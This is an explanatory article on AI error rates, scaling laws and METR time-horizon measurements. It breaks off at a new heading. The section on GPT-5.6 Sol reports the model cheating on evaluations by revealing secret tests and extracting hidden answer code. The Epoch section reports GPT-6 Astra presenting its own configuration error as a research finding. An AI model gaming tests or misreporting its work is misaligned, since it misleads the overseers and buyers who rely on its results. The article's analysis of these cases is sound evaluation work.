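# Are AI systems too error-prone to work unsupervised, and will data and hardware costs slow their progress?

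## What does the argument claim?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Agents also run on them, and use software tools to take a series of actions, such as searching files, running code and sending messages, until they have finished a task. Companies sell chatbots and agents for office work and programming, and people disagree about how much of that work a buyer can leave unsupervised.

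A common sceptical view is that current AI systems make too many mistakes to be used unsupervised, that is, without a person checking each output or action before it takes effect. Sceptics usually also predict that the systems will not improve fast enough to change this, because the text they learn from is running out and computing hardware is becoming too expensive. Either claim can be true without the other. The prediction also depends on how companies build these models.

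### How a language model learns

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A token is a unit of text that averages about 0.8 of an English word. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that training sets, so that the right token becomes slightly more likely in similar places. Nobody has to label anything because the correct next token is already in the text, which made the web a convenient source of training data.

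Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, described the simple version in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. The model receives a problem and takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution. A grader scores the result, and that single score is the training signal for every step. On a long task, the model learns nothing until it has a finished result to grade. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can do the grading, so nobody needs to write an example answer. Reinforcement learning needs far less human text than pretraining, but each long attempt uses a lot of computing and teaches the model little.

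All this arithmetic is the training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference compute is the arithmetic a trained model uses each time it answers or acts. A company pays for a training run once and for inference at every use. A model may also do better without training on more data if it uses more inference compute to reason at length before answering, or to draft several answers and pick one.

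### The scaling law

The expectation that more text and more compute will yield a better model rests on a measured regularity, known as a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, produced the best-known version, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes their approach as widely used. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

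**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the finished model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training text. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit.

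Training compute is roughly **C ≈ 6 × N × D**, so model size (N) and the amount of training text (D) share one compute budget. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the factor of 6 covers a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter. On a fixed budget, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. Loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, because at that point a little more compute would help equally whether it went to size or text. Since α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that with exponents near 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, the ratio is 20 to 1.

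Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and beat it across a large range of tasks. However, the constants they published for the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other two methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph in the paper and traced the discrepancy to a fitting program that had stopped too early. Their refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2085 and β = 0.37, which brings the guide back to about 20 tokens per parameter.

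The unrounded constants can be used to calculate how a shortage of training text would affect loss. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor, E. Training can still reduce the remaining 0.157. The table shows how that remainder changes as compute grows, first with model size and training text growing equally, then with all the extra compute going into model size.

| Training compute | Loss above E, size and text both growing | Loss above E, text fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens |
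|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's (about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP) | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 10 times as much | 0.104 | 0.112 |
| 100 times as much | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.075 |

The figures extrapolate the law well beyond the models it was fitted to, and they assume that every token is new to the model, so only their general shape is reliable. Even when nothing is scarce, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss. Diminishing returns were always part of the formula, so they are not evidence of a new obstacle. A text shortage does little harm at first, and the two columns barely differ at ten times the compute. But if the amount of text stays fixed, no model of any size gets below 0.075, a level that balanced growth passes before compute has grown a hundredfold.

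How much text a growing model needs also depends on which scaling law one uses. In a 2020 OpenAI study, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended only 1.8 times as much text for each tenfold increase in compute, or about three times as much for a hundredfold increase. Hoffmann and colleagues later raised the latter figure to ten times, which is why much of the worry about text dates from their correction. Companies further increase the demand for text by overtraining, which means training a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They often do this because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a small model is cheap to run.

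### The argument, step by step

Laid out in full, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Present systems err too often to work without a person checking.
2. Past gains came from more training text and more compute.
3. Good text that the models have not yet used is running out.
4. More compute costs too much for companies to keep adding it at the old rate.
5. So progress will slow.
6. So the errors will remain, and people will have to go on checking.

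The first premise is about how often current AI systems make errors and how much error a given job can tolerate, so the supply of text or chips has no bearing on it. Someone could accept this premise and expect the problem to be gone in two years, or reject it because current systems are already good enough for a particular job and still think that progress is about to stop.

The premises about text and about cost are separate too, but they interact. If compute becomes too expensive, companies will train on fewer tokens than they otherwise would, and the remaining text will last longer. But most ways around a text shortage require compute, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and the production of synthetic data, which is training data written by models rather than people. A company with plenty of compute but no new text therefore has more options than one with plenty of text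 but no additional compute. This makes the cost premise more important to the argument than the data premise, although the data premise gets most of the publicity.

The premises about text and cost imply slower progress only if **no other source of improvement is large enough to make up the difference**, an assumption that usually goes unstated. Other possible sources include better algorithms, more careful selection of the text that companies already have, reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks, synthetic data, longer reasoning, and firms' private records. The evidence on these is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pretraining. It also finds that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, which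 it attributes to pruning, deduplicating and curating the data. A single comparison on selected benchmarks is limited evidence, but it is enough to show that the unstated assumption needs its own supporting argument.

Slower progress also doesn't imply lasting errors. If improvement only slows, systems will still become good enough for a given job, but later. For errors to stay at their current level, improvement must nearly stop, and such a plateau is a much stronger forecast than a slowdown. The scaling law also concerns loss, which measures how badly a model predicts tokens, while agents are hired for other work, such as processing invoices. If loss is a poor guide to how often an agent gets an invoice wrong, then a slower fall in loss is weak evidence that those errors will continue.

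### Who has made it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is the argument's most persistent advocate. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 10 March 2022), he conceded that deep learning, the technique behind language models, works well when stakes are low and rough results are enough. For radiology or driverless cars, where one error can kill someone, he judged it "just not good enough". He called scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever" and argued that they tracked how well models predict words, but models needed to improve at comprehension. His objection that scaling improves the wrong thing would hold even if text were unlimited. He proposed combining neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

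Three years later, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 19 February 2025) declared that pure scaling had failed to produce human-level general intelligence. Marcus pointed to Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of its predecessor but whose output still included a made-up earthquake in Montana. This example is a fair reply to anyone who promised that scale would eliminate errors, but showing that scale had failed to reduce them would require error rates.

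The 2025 piece is more useful because it defends the unstated premise, which few other sceptics try to do. Marcus allowed that longer reasoning would help for a while and on some problems, but gave reasons to doubt that it would be enough. The demonstrations all came from mathematics and coding, where companies can generate masses of verified training data, and the open-ended world offers nothing similar. The reasoning systems also still made things up and were expensive to run. The point about verification is the most fundamental, because it would hold however cheap the systems became. *“AI空头”思考*, by 龙 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports a later podcast in which Marcus said pure scaling ended in about 2024. He credited the gains since then to code interpreters and to "harnesses", the conventional software that surrounds a model, both of which he traces to symbolic AI. This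 may vindicate his 2022 remedy, but it is a problem for the forecast, because it grants that something other than scale is improving the systems.

Sceptics often quote Sutskever, who accepts their premise about data but rejects their conclusion. At the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver on 13 December 2024, he said that pretraining as the field knew it "will unquestionably end" because compute was growing while data was not, and "we have but one internet" (Reuters, *Smarter AI will become more unpredictable, ChatGPT creator says*, 2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* reports that he also used the phrase "peak data", which caught on, and compared training data to fossil fuel. In the same talk, he listed agents, synthetic data and more inference compute as ways forward, and predicted superintelligent machines.

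In an interview with Patel a year later, he was closer to the sceptics in one respect. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he called it fundamental that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He proposed a return to research. He has an interest in being right about this, because his start-up, Safe Superintelligence, is relying on new research to compete with rivals that have far more money.

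Neema Raphael, the chief data officer of Goldman Sachs, gave the bluntest version of the data premise. "We've already run out of data," he said on the bank's podcast, *AI Exchanges* (2025), in an episode recorded on 25 September 2025. When the host asked whether this would restrain the technology, Raphael said, "No, I don't think so," citing synthetic data and large stores of unused company data. He speaks with some authority about company data, but to show that data has run out he offered little more than the popular hypothesis that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its model on another model's output. Estimates of how much text is left are a better guide.

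So of the three, only Marcus holds anything like the whole argument. AI100, an expert panel that Stanford University convenes every five years, also holds only part of it. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) summarises the panel's November 2026 findings that scaling is running short of new high-quality data and that compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel still expects a next phase built on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

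### Three meanings of "slowing"

Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. The engineer Omid Sardari remarks in *Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress* that "diminishing returns" covers several related claims. "Slowing" can likewise mean slower growth in inputs (text, chips, power, money), in capability, or in usefulness to buyers.

In 2026, Stanford bodies published findings on AI's inputs, capability and usefulness. Stanford HAI's annual survey reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. That figure includes chips for running models as well as for training them, but does not cover text data. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes AI's abilities as "advancing quickly". The AI100 panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and concluded that AI "is not yet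 paying its way". These findings are compatible, though a sceptic and an enthusiast could each cite one and believe it refutes the other.

The sceptical argument shifts between these senses without notice. Its premises about text and cost concern inputs, "progress will slow" concerns capability, and the conclusion about checking concerns what a buyer gets. Marcus's most recent restatement, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus 2026, written on 13 November), is mainly about what buyers and investors get. He acknowledges an argument that the systems are becoming more reliable and replies that they "may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested". That could be true even if capability grows very quickly, because it depends on how much investors have spent and how much price competition reduces sellers' profits.

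Checking can also make an agent's usefulness improve at a different rate from its capability. Suppose the agent's error rate halves every year. While someone must still read everything it produces, the buyer saves little, and the technology seems to the buyer not to improve. In the year the error rate drops below what the buyer can tolerate, the reading stops and most of its cost disappears at once, although the agent improved no faster that year than in any other.

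## How often do current models get software work wrong?

Programming is a good place to test the sceptics' first premise, about current error rates, because researchers can often check a program by running it. But a single error rate would be of little use, because it would depend mostly on which tasks the tester picked. An agent that rarely fails at a five-minute fix may usually fail at a job that would take an engineer a month.

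Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), proposed a way round this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They rank tasks by how long a skilled person takes to complete them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to a chosen level, usually 50%. The measure caught on quickly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

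### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a collection of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which it introduced in January 2026 and describes in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained and has a clear definition of success, so a program can score the result as a pass or a fail.

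Next, METR finds out how long people take. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human time, a researcher or outside expert estimates one.

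The agent then attempts each task, typically six to eight times. METR uses staff and software to search the records for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a loophole, and normally counts those runs as failures.

For each model, METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures:

**p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The number h is the 50% horizon: when t equals h, the formula gives one half. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, and it gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that 20 variants of the same puzzle don't dominate the result. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

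**horizon(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)**

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. People often misread it as how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person two hours in well under an hour.

### From 50% to 99%

Few buyers would leave an agent alone with work that it gets wrong half the time, so the horizon at a higher success rate matters more to them. METR originally put the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 137 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for 80%, according to the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

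At 80%, the term (1/p − 1) equals 1/4, so 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β) and β is about 0.8. At 99%, it equals 1/99. Taken at face value, the formula then implies that a model that completes two-hour tasks half the time is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 30 seconds.

The half-minute figure is a poor estimate, so it is weaker evidence for the sceptic than it looks. METR does not publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If the scoring program is faulty on one task in a hundred, those faults alone could account for all the failures a 99% threshold allows. METR still expects the true 99% horizon to grow at a rate similar to the horizons it measures.

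The shape of the curve also distorts the estimates. Alexander Barry examined this problem in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, which METR published in March 2026. Under the formula, success becomes almost certain as tasks get very short, but real models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Such failures would be extremely improbable on a steep curve, so the fitting program flattens it, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon.

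Barry showed how much this matters with Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that had the longest horizon at the time. He changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, then fitted the curve again. Although the change improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The table extends his experiment and the GPT-5 figures to higher success rates, with the 90% and 99% rows extrapolated from the formula. The 80% figure for the real Opus 4.6 data comes from working backwards through the adjustments that Barry tabulates.

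| Success rate | GPT-5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 without its failures on tasks under 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | about 70 minutes | just over 2 hours |
| 90% | 9 minutes | about 18 minutes | about 50 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | about 20 seconds | about 4 minutes |

METR changed its tasks and corrected a fitting mistake between its estimates for the two models, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Even so, the bottom row is absurd, because Opus 4.6's horizon is five times GPT-5's at 50% and nearly three times at 80%, yet the formula rates it less dependable at 99%. A few stray failures on easy tasks are enough to move the 99% estimate from 4 minutes to 20 seconds.

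A sceptic can fairly reply that those stray failures happened, and that occasional failures on trivial tasks are what worry someone who has to leave an agent unsupervised. A model that fails one trivial task in 50 has no 99% horizon, whatever the formula gives. Barry allowed for such failures by trying a version of the curve with a ceiling of 99.5%. He took the idea from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts. So 99% is a demanding standard for people too, at least on a single attempt that nobody reviews.

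Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a further problem by reanalysing the 228 tasks with results from 26 models, without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task's length in that range is almost no guide to whether the model will fail it. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls inside this range, so a small change in its measured success rate could shift the horizon by many minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is also a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

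The 50% figure is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Running the agent again can therefore help only with the last group. But when failures are consistent, a buyer can learn from experience which kinds of job not to give the agent, and a buyer who does so will see a much lower error rate than the average for tasks of the same length.

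### Where the horizons stand now

By early 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged collection as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models failed too few of its tasks. Without failures on the longest tasks, there is little data to constrain that end of the curve. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, METR (2026) tested it before its September release on just five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

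On 20 November 2026, METR published results from new tasks. Some would take people far longer than any in the original collection, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

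According to the update, the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among them, citing a report in The Information, but doesn't give a success rate. METR's headline number is normally the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so about half of such week-long tasks would probably fail.

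The 80% horizon is much shorter, at about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 in METR's results from early 2026. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, has extrapolated METR's chart to later models. Faisal reports ratios from this analysis that imply 80% horizons of about 5 hours for Google and 11 hours for OpenAI. The chart is based on automatically scored tasks, and Naam extrapolated it to show how far the resulting figures exceed what the two companies see internally.

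On tidy, well-specified programming tasks that would take a newcomer most of a day, the best agents at the end of 2026 fail perhaps one time in five. In August 2025, GPT-5 failed that often on tasks that would take a newcomer 25 minutes.

### The model that cheated

All of these figures depend on what counts as success, and that choice mattered a great deal for one model in June 2026. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the January collection of tasks and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard set-up, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

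METR worked out the 50% horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 hours | METR gave none |

The highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, and the lowest is about level with Opus 4.6. The interval is so wide because leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative for METR. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best of its rivals. OpenAI's communications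 and legal teams had to approve the post, although METR says it changed no conclusions at their request.

The usual practice of counting cheating runs as failures seems right for judging unsupervised use. If an agent copies the expected answer, the tests pass but the buyer has no working program, which is worse than an ordinary failure because it looks like a success. However, 11.3 hours may be too low as a measure of ability, because nobody knows whether the model could have done those tasks without cheating. An ordinary software project may have no hidden answer to copy, so the model might have to do the work. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

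The test was designed to run without a person watching, but several people had to interpret its results. None of this supports a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol could do seven weeks of work.

### Objections to the tasks

Critics of METR's method, including several inside METR, have concentrated on the long tasks, the margins of error and the tidiness of the work.

METR's January collection has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR measured human times for 5 of these and used estimates for the other 26. When Barry compared such estimates with measured times, about 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. Even a single timed attempt by a professional was within a factor of three only about 80% of the time.

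Errors of this size bias the result as well as making it less precise. The tasks recorded as longest tend to be ones whose length somebody overestimated, so a model that completes a "20-hour" task may have done only 12 hours' work. Barry's rough correction for this lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, though he could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. The correction slightly raised the model's 80% horizon. In a simpler check, he treated every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10–15%, so the long horizons don't depend on a few very inaccurate estimates.

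METR has responded to the shortage by adding longer tasks, but the human times for the November tasks are still mostly estimates, as Faisal notes. Measured times are expensive to collect. To time three experts on a week-long task, METR would have to pay for three weeks of work, and some of the experts might fail.

METR averages only the successful human attempts at a task, which can make tasks seem shorter than they are. If two out of five experts finish a task in an hour and the other three give up, METR records it as a one-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking the failures into account would raise the models' horizons by 28–47%. Leaving them out therefore makes AI look less capable than it is, while the errors in the longest task lengths have the opposite effect.

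The margins of error are wide. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 on the January tasks runs from 117 to 480 minutes. Switching from the old tasks to the new ones raised the model's central estimate by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. METR says that the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals, and that the extra tasks have narrowed the intervals for recent models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

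A few tasks can still greatly affect a model's measured horizon. About 15% of the collection is public, and a model might have seen those tasks in training. When Barry removed them, most models' 50% horizons hardly changed, but Opus 4.6's dropped by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from a few research tasks that reward repeated optimisation. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry ran simple checks and found no sign of memorisation. He concluded that the model is probably just good at that kind of work.

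These uncertainties are serious for predicting when AI will be able to do a month's work, but they matter less for estimating how often agents fail today. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the variation between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Whether Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is really 30 minutes or 160, it would still fail one in five tasks of that length, which is ordinary in a programmer's day.

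The more damaging objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. METR accepts most of this, and describes its tasks as much "cleaner". Most jobs involve other people, and a program can't score success in them. The professionals who set the human times also started each task without prior context. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and says that its times probably overstate how long an experienced team member would need. The person who maintains the code, whose time an employer hopes to save, might need only half an hour for a task that METR lists at two hours.

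METR argues that the trend holds in other fields, since it found horizons growing exponentially in several domains, though at different levels. It expects the absolute values to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. This is a reasonable defence of the chart as a record of progress, but with that much variation, a company can't use the chart to predict how often an agent will fail there.

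### How agents do on a company's own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, dated 18 November 2026, examines how much coding agents speed up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven. According to OpenAI's figures, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents now complete 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve watching a model in training for signs of trouble, but fail 75% of the time on complex programming for inference, the software that runs a trained model.

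If OpenAI counts those two to four hours in human working time, as METR does, its agents' 50% horizon on real research tasks is around two or three hours. That is close to GPT-5's horizon on METR's tasks fifteen months earlier, and far short of the working week that GPT-6 Astra reaches on METR's new tasks. Newsroom America and Faisal both present the OpenAI report alongside METR's update, and Faisal writes that OpenAI found its models weaker on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

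The gap looks even wider at an 80% success rate. Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. These ratios are rough, because the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment and employees don't give agents a random sample of their work. They may hand over the jobs they find hardest, or send requests too vague to give a colleague. But such differences can't easily explain a factor of 30 or 40, and the data comes from companies that have good reason to want their agents to look good.

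OpenAI's figures also vary too much by task for an average to reveal much. The agents fail at about one in five training-run checks and at three in four complex inference jobs, so a team could find them fairly dependable or nearly useless depending on which of the two it assigned them.

### Code that passes its tests

The people responsible for the software may not want an agent's code even when it passes every test. Tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, so a change can pass them and still be hard to read, duplicate existing code, or leave out a permission check. Tests often miss security flaws because a program with such a flaw usually works normally for honest users.

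In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, AI agents try to fix real problems in open-source software, and their changes are then tested. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, about changes from then-recent agents that had passed these tests. In a March 2026 entry in its *Notes*, METR reported that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them into the main version of the project.

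On those numbers, an agent that scores 80% on the benchmark would produce an acceptable change for only about 40% of the problems. Not every rejected change is wrong, because maintainers also reject working code that ignores the project's conventions. A human contributor would normally get comments and a chance to revise. METR similarly says that benchmark scores can mislead people about how useful agents are "without more elicitation or human feedback". More of the changes might well have been acceptable after a round of comments, but a person would have had to read the code and write those comments, so the agent would not have been working unsupervised.

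In earlier follow-up work, METR had also found that agents did substantially worse when its researchers judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

Newer agents will pass more tests than the ones whose changes the maintainers judged, but passing more tests does not by itself mean that a larger share of the passing changes is good enough to merge. As long as that share stays near half, someone has to read every change to tell whether it should be merged.

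## How often do assistants get office work and factual questions wrong?

Most office work, such as a research plan or an advertisement, can't be tested automatically the way software can. To measure error rates, researchers usually need people to judge the work as they would judge a colleague's. Groups that did this in 2026 found that the best models failed more than half the time, and every time on some kinds of work. On factual questions, a model's error rate depends heavily on whether it guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

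### An employer's own standard

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested six leading models on work that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The work fell into five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded each result against a rubric, a list of what Epoch expects from an employee doing the same job. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The top scorers in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the models' work if a person had submitted it.

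In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other language models. It set the token budget, which limits how much text each tested model can produce, too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then treated the missing answers as a key finding about what the tested models could do, when its own settings had caused them. Many people could make the first mistake, but the second matters more for unsupervised use, because a manager who read only the conclusions would have learned something false with no hint of the error.

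The 65% score doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to doing these jobs, because they may be earning their points on the easier rubric items, as Hong and colleagues point out. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involve taste or inferring a pattern from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer produced a clean and simple one.

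In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) extended the test to newer models in November. None of the six met the standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's own index of general capability. Leading on benchmarks therefore did not mean a model could do the work of one small research group.

The way Epoch chooses its tasks makes this result look somewhat worse for AI than it is. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them, only the tasks that models still fail remain in the test. Some of the charts are still unacceptable, though, and someone has to catch them.

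### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the freelancer's finished work. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and human evaluators decide whether a paying client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

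When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of its 240 projects, or 6. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 8.3%.

Some failures in the July results came close to acceptable work. One client wanted a computer model of an existing engagement ring, with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut. Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, and a client who looked only at that would have accepted the work, but the 3D model behind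 it was untextured and misshapen.

In the index's first paper, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that 45.6% of failures involved work below professional quality and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed deliverables. Missing pieces are easy to spot, but recognizing poor quality takes someone who knows the trade, and the Center for AI Safety found that an AI judge was a bad substitute. It built an agent to inspect the projects and set its threshold so that its overall pass rate on older models matched that of the human judges. The agent then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%. Judging a 3D model properly requires opening it in the right software and looking around, which is the sort of work agents are still poor at.

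The agents in the July tests worked under favourable conditions. Each had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Claude Fable 5. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision. An office worker who types one request into a chatbot will probably get worse results on this kind of project.

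On the other hand, the standard is a paid professional's work, and a result that falls slightly short counts the same as a useless one. A designer might have been able to fix some of the roughly 200 projects that Claude Fable 5 failed in only an hour. That would be a large saving for the client, but it would require the designer to check the work.

### Routine computer work, and whose work to count

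Many office jobs require less craft than designing a ring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates ordinary computer software, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulations, it also took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75. These scores are higher than those agents get on freelance projects, but losing or garbling a quarter of customer updates would still be a serious problem for a company.

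Any overall error rate depends on which jobs the testers include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise two broad tests, OpenAI's GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. Kan and colleagues argue that AI's economic impact is very uneven, so a test of the best models should focus on the fields where those models will matter most. They add that many tasks already don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Their own test has 206 tasks from 11 such fields, including chip design, law and biology.

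This is a sensible way to rank new models, but it is less useful for judging whether a typical office can let an assistant work unsupervised. That would require the broad sample that Kan and colleagues reject, which includes government clerks and estate agents. Their results also show that an overall ranking can be a poor guide for a particular buyer. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the whole test, but they rate it as bad at software engineering.

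### Work that calls for judgement

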